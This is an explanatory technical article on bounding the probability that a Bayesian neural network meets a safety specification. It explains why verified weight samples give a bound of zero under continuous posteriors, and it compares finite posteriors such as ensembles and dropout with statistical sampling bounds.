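# Why sampled safe weights give vacuous bounds when a neural network's posterior is continuous

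## What does it mean to bound the probability that a Bayesian neural network is safe?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. It gives a range of answers to each input, one for each setting of its weights, and the spread among them indicates how unsure the model is. Such networks appeal to people who build safety-critical systems, partly because ordinary networks can change their answer when someone alters the input imperceptibly. Since the weights are random, whether a Bayesian network behaves acceptably is random too, so one has to ask how probable acceptable behaviour is. One can prove a lower bound on that probability by sampling some weight settings, checking each one, and adding up the probabilities of those that pass. For the distributions in common use, this bound is exactly zero, even if every sampled network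 passes.

### Networks and their posteriors

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a function that multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector w contains all the weights and biases, and f^w(x) is the output of the network with parameters w at input x. Once w is fixed, f^w is a deterministic function.

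Bayesian training starts from a prior, a distribution p(w) that expresses which weights seem plausible before any data arrive. The training data D then reweight it according to Bayes' rule,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w),

where p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. The result is the posterior. To turn the proportionality into an equation one has to integrate the right-hand side over all weight vectors, and because the network is non-linear in its weights this integral has no usable closed form. Practitioners therefore approximate.

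The most common approximation in work on safety bounds is diagonal Gaussian variational inference. It uses a distribution q(w) in which each weight j independently follows a normal distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring q as close as possible to the true posterior, by some measure of the difference between distributions. Independence reduces the computation because, for a network with 1,000 weights, q needs only 1,000 variances, whereas a normal distribution that also tracked how the weights vary together would need 500,500 variances and covariances. However, q misses any dependence between weights in the true posterior. In practice, people draw networks from q, so "the posterior" will mean q, and a guarantee about q applies to the networks people use, however well q matches the exact posterior.

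A normal distribution is continuous, so it gives positive probability to ranges of values but probability zero to any single value. The same is true of a product of normal distributions, so every individual weight vector has probability zero under q. By contrast, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another standard way to approximate the posterior, returns a finite list of weight vectors. If we treat that list as the posterior, each vector on it is an atom, a point with positive probability.

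### What counts as safe

To prove that a network behaves correctly, one must first define correct behaviour. For an image classifier, one easily stated requirement is that small changes to a picture leave its classification unchanged. This is weaker than requiring the correct classification, but Bollig points out that defining correctness in full looks hopeless at first, since anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would hardly need the network.

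A safety requirement of this kind can be written as a specification (T, S), where T is a set of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. The network meets the specification if it maps every input in T into S. For example, given a photograph of a traffic sign, T could contain every image in which each pixel value differs from the photograph by at most 2/255. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane et al., 2023) uses this setting for colour images made up of 2,352 numbers each, so T is a 2,352-dimensional box containing infinitely many images. The network outputs a score for each class, and S is the set of outputs in which the correct class scores at least as high as every other. Each comparison between two classes is a linear inequality, so S is a region with flat faces.

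*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) also covers a network that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. T is a range of encounters, described by distance, vertical separation and the movement of both aircraft. If S is the set of outputs that score "descend" highest, for example, the network is safe when "descend" scores highest for every encounter in T. In a regression task, T can be an interval of inputs and S an interval of tolerable predictions.

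For a given specification, a weight vector w is safe if f^w(x) lies in S for every x in T. The safe set H is the set of all safe weight vectors. The quantity of interest is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe:

P_safe = Prob_{w ~ q}( f^w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T ).

Because "for every x" is inside the probability, a drawn network counts as safe only if it is right on every input in T. Suppose a posterior gave probability one half to each of two networks, the first wrong only on picture A and the second wrong only on picture B, with both pictures in T. For any one picture, a drawn network would be right with probability at least one half, but P_safe would be zero because neither network is right on all of T. Wicker and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that P_safe can never exceed the lowest probability of a correct answer at any single input. The definition uses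 no probability distribution over the inputs. It covers the worst case, as if an opponent saw the drawn network and then chose the input from T.

P_safe also differs from the reliability of the averaged prediction. Users of a Bayesian network often draw many weight vectors and average the resulting class probabilities before deciding. Wicker and colleagues treat the reliability of this average as a separate property called decision robustness. For one image of a 50 km/h sign, they prove that the averaged probability of the class "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for every image within 2/255. This bound applies to the average, whereas P_safe is the share of networks that individually satisfy the specification on all of T.

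### From outputs to weights

Fix a weight vector and the statement "f^w(x) is in S for every x in T" becomes plainly true or plainly false. It is true exactly when w belongs to H. So the event that a drawn network is safe and the event that the drawn w lands in H are the same event, and their probabilities are equal:

P_safe = ∫_H q(w) dw.

The right-hand side is the mass of H, meaning the probability that the posterior gives to it. Wicker and colleagues state the identity as a proposition and regard it as a trivial consequence of the definitions, which it is. It is still useful because the inputs now matter only through the shape of H. The remaining problem is to find how much of a known distribution falls inside a region of weight space.

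The identity also lets us bound P_safe from below without knowing all of H. If we can prove that a set of weights lies inside H and can calculate the set's mass, then that mass is a lower bound on P_safe, because it cannot exceed the mass of H.

A network with two weights makes this concrete. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the function

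f^w(x) = ReLU(w2 · ReLU(w1 · x)),

with w1 and w2 independent and each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The only input in T is x = 1, and an output is acceptable if it is at most 1.

With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, the inner ReLU gives 1 and the output is 0.5, so the weight vector is safe. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the output is 2, which is unsafe. If w1 is negative, the inner ReLU gives 0, so the network outputs 0 for any w2. If w1 is positive and w2 is negative, the outer ReLU gives 0. The output can be unsafe only when both weights are positive, and then it equals their product. H is therefore the whole plane except the region where w1 > 0, w2 > 0 and w1·w2 > 1.

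The mass of that excluded region takes one integral. For each positive value a of the first weight, the second must exceed 1/a, so the region has mass

∫_0^∞ φ(a) · (1 − Φ(1/a)) da ≈ 0.052,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Hence P_safe ≈ 0.948. Three of the four quadrants are safe throughout and contribute 0.75, and the safe part of the remaining quadrant contributes about 0.198.

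Even in this example, points between two safe weight vectors can be unsafe, so H is not convex. The vectors (3, 0.3) and (0.3, 3) are both safe, each with product 0.9, but their midpoint, (1.65, 1.65), has product 2.72 and is unsafe.

### Why nobody computes P_safe exactly

The example is easy because T contains a single input and there are only two weights. In a realistic network, checking even one weight vector is hard. Suppose we want to know whether some input in T leads a fixed ReLU network to an output outside S. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is linear in x, and linear programming quickly finds a violating input if one exists for that pattern. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that naive enumeration runs into this exponential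 growth in practice too.

Katz and colleagues also claimed that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for every instance would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems for which none has been found in decades. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. They use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the short proof, because a violating input might take too many digits to write down. The problem therefore becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs is capped.

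Strictly, deciding whether a network has a safety violation is NP-complete and deciding whether it is safe is coNP-complete, though the literature on Bayesian neural networks usually calls the safety question NP-complete. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves coNP-completeness for robustness of classification. The distinction doesn't affect the running time of an exact method, because a program that answers one question answers the other. Making the network simpler doesn't help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the safety question stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that finding a violation is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide.

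These statements concern the worst case, and one can often still check a particular small network. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

Computing P_safe takes more than one such check, since it depends on the safety of every weight vector in the posterior's support. Batten and colleagues conclude that exact calculation is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. A fixed network can be treated as a posterior with all its probability on one weight vector. P_safe is then 1 if the network is safe and 0 if it is not, so a program that computed P_safe exactly for every posterior would also solve the single-network problem. Continuous posteriors do not avoid this difficulty, because a normal distribution that is narrow enough around a weight vector w gives a P_safe near 1 if w is safe with some margin, and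 near 0 if w is unsafe.

With fixed weights, the network is piecewise linear in its input, and the strongest exact methods rely on this. Once the weights vary too, weights from different layers multiply one another, as w1 and w2 do in the example, and the constraints become polynomials. Batten and colleagues say this is why exact tools based on mixed-integer linear programming do not carry over directly.

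### Three things a lower bound can be

Since P_safe can't be computed exactly, one looks for a number p and an argument that P_safe ≥ p. A sound bound holds with certainty, so if a sound method returns 0.9, at least 90% of the posterior's mass lies in H. A statistical bound comes from drawing random weight vectors, checking each one, and inferring a bound from the share that pass. It holds with a confidence 1 − δ that the user chooses in advance. With δ = 0.01, at most about one in a hundred repetitions of the whole procedure would give a false bound. This δ is separate from P_safe, which is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe.

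Whether a person wants a certified bound or an estimate depends on what they have to answer for. Wicker and colleagues argue in 2020 that safety-critical applications need certified values, and an engineer who must defend a collision-avoidance system has good reason to prefer a bound with no residual chance of error. A developer comparing a few trained models may care more about getting a close estimate quickly. An estimate can also show how loose a bound is. To check their own sound bounds, Wicker and colleagues drew 500 weight vectors from each posterior and compared the bound with the share of safe networks among them.

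However, a sound bound can be vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible value of P_safe. For example, "P_safe is at least 0" is true of every network. A lower bound of 0 is not evidence that the network is unsafe, because a method can return 0 for an excellent network if it fails to find any safe set with positive mass.

In the two-weight example, every weight vector with w1 ≤ 0 is safe, and half of the posterior's mass lies there, so P_safe ≥ 0.5 is a sound and informative bound. Adding the vectors with w1 > 0 and w2 ≤ 0 raises the bound to 0.75, while the true value is 0.948. Safe boxes of weights in the remaining quadrant can close part of that gap. Individually verified weight vectors can't raise the bound, however many are checked, because each one has probability zero.

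## Why do finitely many safe weight vectors add up to a bound of zero?

The posterior probability of any set of verified safe weight vectors is a sound lower bound on P_safe. If the posterior is continuous, this probability is zero for any finite list of vectors, and even for a countably infinite one.

### From one vector to a list

Take a single weight w that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. What is the probability that it equals some number a exactly? If w equals a, then w also lies between a − ε and a + ε, whatever positive ε we choose. The density of the normal distribution never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)), so an interval of length 2ε has probability at most

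2ε / (σ√(2π)).

The probability that w = a is at most this for every ε, and we can make ε as small as we like, so it is zero. The probability of drawing a particular weight vector v is also zero, because the first weight drawn would have to equal the first entry of v, and that has probability zero.

The second step uses countable additivity. This is the rule that the probability of several non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities, provided that we can number the events 1, 2, 3 and so on. "The draw equals w¹" and "the draw equals w²" can't both happen if w¹ and w² differ, so for n different verified vectors

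P_safe ≥ q({w¹, …, wⁿ}) = 0 + … + 0 = 0.

The bound is sound but vacuous.

Because the rule allows infinitely many events, an endless list of weight vectors also has mass zero, even if it comes arbitrarily close to every point of weight space. The vectors whose entries are all rational numbers form such a list, since we can number them and there is one within any distance of any weight vector. We can also show directly that their mass is zero by putting a box of mass at most ε/2 around the first vector, ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on. The boxes cover the whole list and have total mass at most ε, which can be as small as we like.

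Each weight vector has probability zero, yet all of them together have probability 1. This is consistent because the addition rule applies only to events that we can number 1, 2, 3, and so on, and there are too many weight vectors to number this way. For the same reason, a box of weights can have positive probability even though every point in it has probability zero.

A finite list of unsafe vectors gives an equally useless upper bound. P_safe is 1 minus the mass of the unsafe weight vectors, so any set of weights that we can prove unsafe gives an upper bound, as Wicker and colleagues set out in their 2023 paper. A finite list has mass zero, so the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1. Suppose we draw and check a million weight vectors in the two-weight example. About 948,000 will be safe and 52,000 unsafe, but adding up their probabilities proves only that P_safe lies between 0 and 1.

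### A box with no width

The same zero comes out of the formula that people use to compute bounds. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues give the mass of a weight box under a diagonal normal posterior. If the box allows weight j to range from l_j to u_j, its mass is

∏_j ½ [ erf((μ_j − l_j) / (σ_j√2)) − erf((μ_j − u_j) / (σ_j√2)) ].

Here erf is the error function, and each factor is the probability that a normally distributed weight falls between l_j and u_j. The factors multiply because the weights are independent.

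A single weight vector is a box in which every l_j equals u_j. The two erf terms in each factor are then equal, so every factor is 0 and so is the product. In the two-weight example, a box around the safe vector (1, 0.5) with half-width 0.1 has mass 0.0034. With half-width 0.01 the mass is about 0.000034, and with half-width 0.001 it is about 0.00000034. Dividing the half-width by ten divides the mass by about a hundred, a factor of ten for each weight, so the mass goes to 0 as the half-width does.

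The method of Wicker and colleagues draws weight vectors, puts a box around each, tries to prove each box safe, and adds up the masses of the boxes that pass. The user chooses the half-width of the boxes. At a half-width of 0, each box is a single weight vector, so the proof is usually at its easiest and the method would find as many safe boxes as it ever could, but their total mass would be 0.

### Every value of P_safe fits the same list

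When the posterior is continuous, no other calculation can get a better bound from the checks than adding up probabilities does. For any finite list of safe vectors and any number p from 0 to 1, some set of weight vectors contains the whole list and has posterior mass exactly p, so the checks alone don't rule out any value for the probability of safety.

For a normal posterior, the region starts as all weight vectors whose first weight is at most t, with t chosen so that the region has mass p. In the two-weight example, t = −0.524 gives mass 0.3. Adding the verified safe vectors and removing any that the checks found unsafe doesn't change the mass, because both lists have mass zero. For p = 0, the region is the safe vectors alone, and for p = 1, it is the whole space without the unsafe ones. Normality makes the region easy to describe but isn't required, because Wacław Sierpiński proved in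 1922 that any distribution without atoms has a set of every mass between 0 and 1.

If we know only the results of the checks, the true H could be any of these sets, since each is consistent with every check. We therefore can't prove a claim such as "P_safe is at least 0.1", because it would be false if H were the set of mass 0.05. The same goes for every positive lower bound and every upper bound below 1.

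For a real network, H is never a half-plane with a few extra points scattered outside it. But we know this from a fact about networks that the list of safe weight vectors does not contain. Two kinds of additional fact make the list informative.

Safe vectors are evidence about the mass of H if they were drawn at random from the posterior. The construction above picks the set after seeing the list, whereas the real H was fixed before the draws. If H had mass 0.3, the chance that 100 independent draws all landed in it would be 0.3^100, or about 5 × 10^−53. A run of 100 safe draws is therefore strong evidence against a mass that low, though it doesn't rule it out with certainty. Vectors picked by hand, or found by an optimiser searching for safe networks, don't support this inference.

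The network's output varies continuously with its weights, so a weight vector that is safe with some margin has a neighbourhood of safe vectors, which has positive probability. For a ReLU network, if the region S includes its own boundary, any limit of safe vectors is also safe. So if every vector on the infinite list of fractional vectors were safe, every weight vector would be safe and P_safe would be 1, but the probabilities of the vectors on that list would still sum to 0.

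### Computers store finitely many numbers

Computers store weights with finite precision. A 32-bit format can represent only about four billion different values, so a posterior in a computer's memory is a distribution over a finite set, and its weight vectors have positive probability. Does the proof still apply to such a posterior?

Strictly it does not, but the probabilities that replace the zeros are too small to use. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^−24 apart, which is about 6 × 10^−8. A stored value stands for all the real numbers that round to it, so its probability is the mass of an interval of that length. If the weight has standard deviation 0.001, its density is nowhere above 399, and the probability of any one stored value is at most

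399 × 6 × 10^−8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^−5.

For a small network with 1,000 such weights, independent of one another, we multiply 1,000 of these numbers and get about 10^−4,600 at most. A trillion verified vectors raise the lower bound to about 10^−4,588. A program that computed this in 64-bit arithmetic would print 0, because the smallest positive number in that format is about 5 × 10^−324.

Each vector's probability also depends on the storage format. If we store the same posterior in 64-bit numbers, the probability is below 10^−13,000, while in the common 16-bit format it is about 10^−700. A bound that changes by thousands of orders of magnitude with the storage format does not measure how safe the networks are. As the format becomes finer, these probabilities approach zero, which is their value for a continuous posterior.

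The objection succeeds in one case, when the standard deviation is far smaller than the gap between stored numbers. Nearly every draw then rounds to the same stored vector, which has probability close to 1. But such a posterior amounts to a single fixed network, and in the calculation the standard deviation is about 17,000 times the gap.

### Posteriors that are finite lists

Some approximations to the posterior put all their probability on a manageable number of weight vectors, so checking those vectors one at a time works well.

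The simplest case is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) represents an ensemble of K networks as an approximate posterior with K atoms, each of probability 1/K. If four members of a five-member ensemble pass the safety check, then P_safe ≥ 0.8 is a sound bound. If we also show that the fifth is unsafe, P_safe is exactly 0.8.

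People disagree about whether to call such a list a "posterior". *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes the ensemble's distribution as playing a similar role to a posterior, since it is meant to express the same kind of uncertainty and we average predictions over it in the same way, and then argues for a closer link between the two. For the safety calculation, we only need to know which distribution the networks come from, whatever we call it.

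Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces its list of weight vectors by running a simulation that moves through weight space and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues mentions Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a possible extension, with the caveat that the mass of a box would then need a Monte Carlo estimate, which brings back sampling error. Their 2023 paper instead treats the list itself as the posterior. It sets the box width to zero, so that each box is a single vector, and gives each box the probability that its vector has in the list. This probability is 1/N if all N vectors are different, and a vector that appears twice counts twice.

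So a box of width zero is the right choice for a posterior made of N samples, where it has mass 1/N, although it has mass 0 under a normal posterior. It also makes the bounds faster to compute. For their collision-avoidance networks, Wicker and colleagues computed bounds in 0.073 seconds on average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, against 0.544 seconds with the normal approximation. They attribute the difference to the fact that single points never overlap, so their probabilities need no correction for overlap.

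In the same experiments, Wicker and colleagues certified higher lower bounds on decision robustness, which concerns the averaged prediction, for the networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They read this as a sign of greater robustness, which may be right, and they cite earlier studies that support it. But part of the difference could come from how each posterior is represented. Boxes of finite size always leave out some of a normal distribution, and the lower bound is calculated using the worst case for the part they leave out. A finite list of weight vectors has no such remainder once every vector has been checked.

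### What a guarantee about a list covers

A bound computed from a finite list of weight vectors applies to a system that samples from that list. Suppose an engineer trains a normal posterior, draws 100 networks from it, verifies that 97 are safe, and ships only those 100 networks. If the system picks one of the 100 at random each time it needs a network, P_safe ≥ 0.97 is a sound bound. If the system instead draws a fresh weight vector from the normal posterior each time, the 97 verified vectors have probability zero under that posterior, so the same checks give a sound bound of only 0.

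Other researchers had proposed replacing a Bayesian network with a Gaussian process, which is easier to analyse. In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues objected that any guarantee would "apply to the approximation and not the actual BNN". It would also come without a bound on the error between the two. A finite list of weight vectors has the same defect if we use it as evidence about a continuous distribution.

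A list of sampled weights has mass zero under the continuous posterior at every finite length. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, lengthening the list removes this defect in theory, because the share of the list in any reasonable region approaches the region's true posterior probability as the simulation goes on. But it is hard to know when the simulation has run long enough. Jordahn and colleagues recall the largest experiment of this kind, in which some simulations on a standard image dataset needed more than 60 million passes through the training data to settle. Later work questioned whether even those had explored the whole posterior.

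*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for uncertainty about El Niño, notes that a deep ensemble does not approach the true posterior even in theory, however many members it has, because each member settles at a local peak of the posterior. The share of safe members in an ensemble of ten thousand would be exact for that ensemble but could still be far from the share of safe weights under the exact posterior.

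A finite posterior can still be a reasonable choice. The El Niño study also notes that ensembles tend to predict better than the usual normal approximations. Jordahn and colleagues tested replacing each point of an ensemble with a small continuous distribution around it. They trained each of their models 30 times, built ensembles of up to 20 members on four datasets of images, text and molecules, and compared how much probability the two versions gave to the correct answers. At 20 members, almost every continuous version did worse than the plain ensemble, except for a marginal gain on the molecular data. The continuous versions did slightly better on inputs unlike the training data, though this often reduced their performance on ordinary inputs. An engineer who uses a plain ensemble can therefore compute P_safe by checking each member, and loses little predictive performance on familiar data.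 The engineer does lose coverage, since the answer concerns only 20 networks and can only be a multiple of 0.05.

The experiment also shows that the bound from a list can change abruptly. If every member of an ensemble is safe, the bound is 1. If we then add normal noise to every weight, too little to visibly change any prediction, the same verified vectors give a bound of 0, even though P_safe may have hardly changed.

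### Dropout has too many atoms

Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. If dropout stays on during prediction, each prediction comes from a slightly different network, and researchers have interpreted this as sampling from an approximate posterior. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) describes how a coin toss gives each unit a 0 or a 1, and how multiplying the weight matrices by these values sets whole rows to zero. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) give the resulting distribution, in which each row of weights is zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and takes its trained values with probability 1 − r. A complete set of coin tosses is called a mask, and each mask gives one weight vector.

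There are finitely many masks, so this posterior consists entirely of atoms. With 10 units and a rate of 0.5, there are 1,024 equally likely masks, few enough to check them all. If 900 passed, P_safe would be 900/1,024, or about 0.88. With 1,000 units at the same rate, each mask has probability 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, so a billion safe masks would give a lower bound on P_safe of about 10^−292. Lower rates make some masks more likely, but this doesn't help much. At a rate of 0.1, the most probable mask keeps every unit and has probability 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^−46.

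Even if each vector has positive probability, a list is therefore useful only if the vectors we can check together carry a noticeable share of the total probability. For a large dropout network, we would have to prove whole families of masks safe in a single step. For example, in a network with 1,000 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the masks that keep three particular units have a total probability of 1/8, but there are 2^997 of them.

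Atoms also cause a difficulty in the theory of dropout, again because single points have mass zero. Variational training measures how far the approximate posterior is from the true one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which exists only if the approximate posterior gives probability zero to every set to which the true posterior gives probability zero. With a normal prior, the true posterior gives probability zero to each single weight vector, but the dropout posterior has all its probability on single vectors, so the divergence is undefined. Hron and colleagues analyse two repairs from earlier work. One replaces each point with a very narrow normal distribution, and the other replaces the continuous prior with a distribution on a finite grid.

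Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same training objective as the noise shrinks and the grid becomes finer, up to a constant that does not affect comparisons between posteriors of the same type. The choice of repair still matters for safety bounds. The narrow normal distributions remove every atom, so a list of verified vectors has mass exactly zero, whereas the grid keeps atoms whose mass may be very small.

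### One continuous weight is enough

Many posteriors fix some weights and leave others random. In the last-layer Laplace approximation, one of the methods Jordahn and colleagues use, all layers except the last keep their trained values, and the last layer's weights follow a normal distribution. Any given weight vector still has probability zero, because a draw would have to match its last-layer weights exactly. Even one normally distributed weight among a million fixed ones makes the bound from any finite list zero.

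In the two-weight example, a single random weight is enough to make the bound zero. If w1 is fixed at 1 and w2 stays standard normal, the network's output is ReLU(w2), which is safe when w2 ≤ 1, so P_safe = Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. The interval w2 ≤ 1 gives this probability exactly, but a list of a billion safe values of w2 still gives a lower bound of zero.

The lower bound can be positive when the posterior mixes a continuous distribution with atoms, which are single weight vectors that have positive probability. Suppose a posterior chooses one particular network with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws from a normal distribution. If we verify that this network is safe, P_safe is at least 0.9. Checking more individual vectors cannot raise this bound, because the remaining 0.1 is continuous. In general, a list of checked vectors gives a lower bound equal to the total probability of its safe atoms,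 and an upper bound equal to 1 minus the total probability of its unsafe atoms.

### No density, and still no atoms

Sampled weight vectors give a bound of zero whenever the posterior has a density, but they can also give zero when it has none, as a recent family of posteriors shows.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) saves parameters by writing each m × n weight matrix as W = AB^T, where A is m × r, B is n × r, and r is small. The entries of A and B follow independent normal distributions. With r = 5, a 100 × 100 matrix is built from 1,000 random entries instead of 10,000. The method needs up to 33 times fewer parameters than a five-member deep ensemble, though Toure and Stephens report that ensembles can still do better on data like the training data.

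A matrix of this form has rank at most r, so all its rows are combinations of r basic rows. In the smallest case, a 2 × 2 matrix with r = 1, the entries always satisfy W11·W22 = W12·W21. Four independent normal entries would satisfy that equation with probability zero. Toure and Stephens prove more generally that when r is smaller than both m and n, the matrices of rank at most r have zero volume in the space of all m × n matrices, yet the posterior puts all its probability on them. Such a posterior is called singular, and it can't have a density over the full weight space, because any density integrates to 0 over a set of zero volume, whereas this set has probability 1.

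The posterior has no atoms either. For W to equal one particular 2 × 2 matrix with top-left entry 1, the first entry of B would have to equal 1 divided by the first entry of A. Whatever value A takes, a normally distributed number equals that value with probability zero. A finite list of verified low-rank matrices therefore has mass zero, as it would under an ordinary normal posterior. Toure and Stephens prove singularity for every distribution over A and B, including one that puts all its probability on a single pair of matrices. That posterior would be singular but have an atom of mass 1, so singularity alone doesn't determine whether checking single vectors can give a nonzero bound.

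P_safe cannot be written as the integral of q(w) over H when the posterior has no density, and Batten and colleagues state the integral only for posteriors that have one. The simplest way to compute the mass of H for a low-rank posterior is to treat the entries of A and B as the weights. Multiplying an input by AB^T is the same as multiplying it by B^T and then by A, so the low-rank network is an ordinary network with an extra layer of r units that have no activation function. Its weights are independent and normal, so the formula for the mass of a box applies unchanged.

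## What can random samples prove, if not a certain bound?

A few hundred random draws from a continuous posterior can support a high statistical lower bound on P_safe, even though a finite list of safe weight vectors gives a sound lower bound of only zero.

### Counting safe networks

Suppose we draw N weight vectors independently from q and give each resulting network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a fixed network. If the verifier proves k of the networks safe, then k/N estimates P_safe, the probability that a network drawn from q is safe.

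Verifiers often run out of time. Suppose a verifier checks 500 sampled networks, proves 430 safe and 20 unsafe, and times out on the other 50. Counting those 50 as unsafe, so that k = 430, keeps a lower bound on P_safe valid. The fraction k/500 then estimates the mass of the weight vectors that the verifier can prove safe in the time allowed. Those vectors all lie in H, so their mass can't exceed P_safe. An upper bound requires counting the 50 as safe, so that k = 480.

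How far can k/N be from the truth? Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than θ:

Prob( |k/N − P_safe| > θ ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nθ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2θ²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, N must be at least 5.298 / 0.0002, or 26,492 draws. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of draws, while making δ ten times smaller adds only 11,513.

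Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whatever the value of P_safe, so its bound is looser than necessary when P_safe is near 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of k. Its lower limit is the value of P_safe at which the probability of drawing k or more safe networks out of N is exactly δ. In the two-weight example, where the true P_safe is 0.948, 948 safe draws out of 1,000 give a one-sided lower bound at 99% confidence of 0.900 from Hoeffding and 0.929 from Clopper–Pearson.

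When all N networks are safe, the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form. If P_safe were p, a clean run would have probability p^N. This is below δ whenever p is below δ^(1/N), so with confidence 1 − δ

P_safe ≥ δ^(1/N).

For 500 safe draws and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.991.

| Draws, all safe | Bound at δ = 0.01 | Bound at δ = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.959 |
| 5,000 | 0.9991 | 0.9959 |
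| 50,000 | 0.99991 | 0.9996 |

The textbook interval based on the normal approximation fails when every sampled weight is safe. Its width is calculated from the variation in the sample, which is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for testing control policies, rejects such intervals as unsafe for probabilities near 0 and 1 and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which keep their stated confidence at every sample size.

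These formulas don't depend on the number of weights. Five hundred safe draws give the same bound, 0.991, for a network with two weights and for one with four million, because each draw counts only as a pass or a fail. A larger network is harder to verify, though, and the verifier has to check it 500 times.

### Cardelli and colleagues, 2019

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this kind of estimate to Bayesian networks, and knew of no earlier guarantees that took the random weights fully into account. They estimated the probability that some input in T makes the drawn network's class probabilities differ from those at a reference input by more than a chosen tolerance. One minus this probability resembles P_safe, except that S depends on the weights, because it contains the outputs near the drawn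 network's own output at the reference input. In another version, they drew a class at random from the network's class probabilities and checked whether any input in T would change it, so a network that is unsure about an image tends to count as less safe.

Each check takes a lot of computation, so Cardelli and colleagues wanted to stop as early as possible. They aimed for an error of at most 0.075 with 92.5% confidence, which takes 292 draws under Hoeffding's inequality. Massart's sharper inequality requires fewer when the probability is near 0 or 1, but how many depends on the probability being estimated. They therefore sampled sequentially. After each draw, the program verifies the network, updates the count and computes a 95% confidence interval for the unknown probability. It then calculates how many draws Massart's inequality would require at the end of the interval nearer to one half,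 and stops once it has made that many draws or 292, whichever is smaller. If the interval lies entirely below 0.1, 171 draws are enough, and if it lies entirely above 0.9, 181 are.

Cardelli and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, normal variational inference and dropout. In one task, a network with 512 hidden units had to tell handwritten ones from sevens. A verifier checked every input in T, but T could vary only a small patch of the image because the verifier didn't scale further. As the tolerance tightened, the estimated robustness under dropout fell sharply from 1 to 0, almost as it would for a single fixed network. Under the other two methods it changed gradually. They suggest that dropout may underestimate uncertainty when someone is attacking the network.

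For all ten digits, and for a convolutional network with 4.3 million weights that distinguished two kinds of traffic sign, they replaced the verifier with gradient-based attacks on each drawn network. A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, so the count can include unsafe networks. A bound computed from it may therefore exceed P_safe, but it is a valid bound on the probability that a drawn network resists those attacks. On the traffic signs, the networks from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resisted best, though they were sometimes less accurate. The estimates took about two minutes per digit image. Each has a permitted error of 0.075, so the estimates for two training methods must differ by more than 0.15 to guarantee a difference between them.

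### Sampling inputs instead of weights

Much of the recent work on statistical verification fixes the weights and samples inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) builds on sound verifiers that enclose a network's output between two linear functions. To build these functions, a verifier needs a range for each neuron that holds for every input in T, and sound ranges grow very wide in deep layers. Marzari and colleagues instead draw inputs uniformly from T and use the smallest and largest values that each neuron takes on those inputs.

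With n sampled inputs, the smallest value seen at a neuron is a correct lower limit for at least a fraction R of T, with probability 1 − R^n. This is the all-safe formula with inputs in place of weights. The limit may fail on the rest of T, which is where an attacker would look. Marzari and colleagues therefore widen each range with extreme value theory, which uses the gaps between the most extreme samples to estimate how far away the true extreme is. If p is the permitted chance of error at each end of a range, the guarantee for a network with m neurons covers every input in T with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

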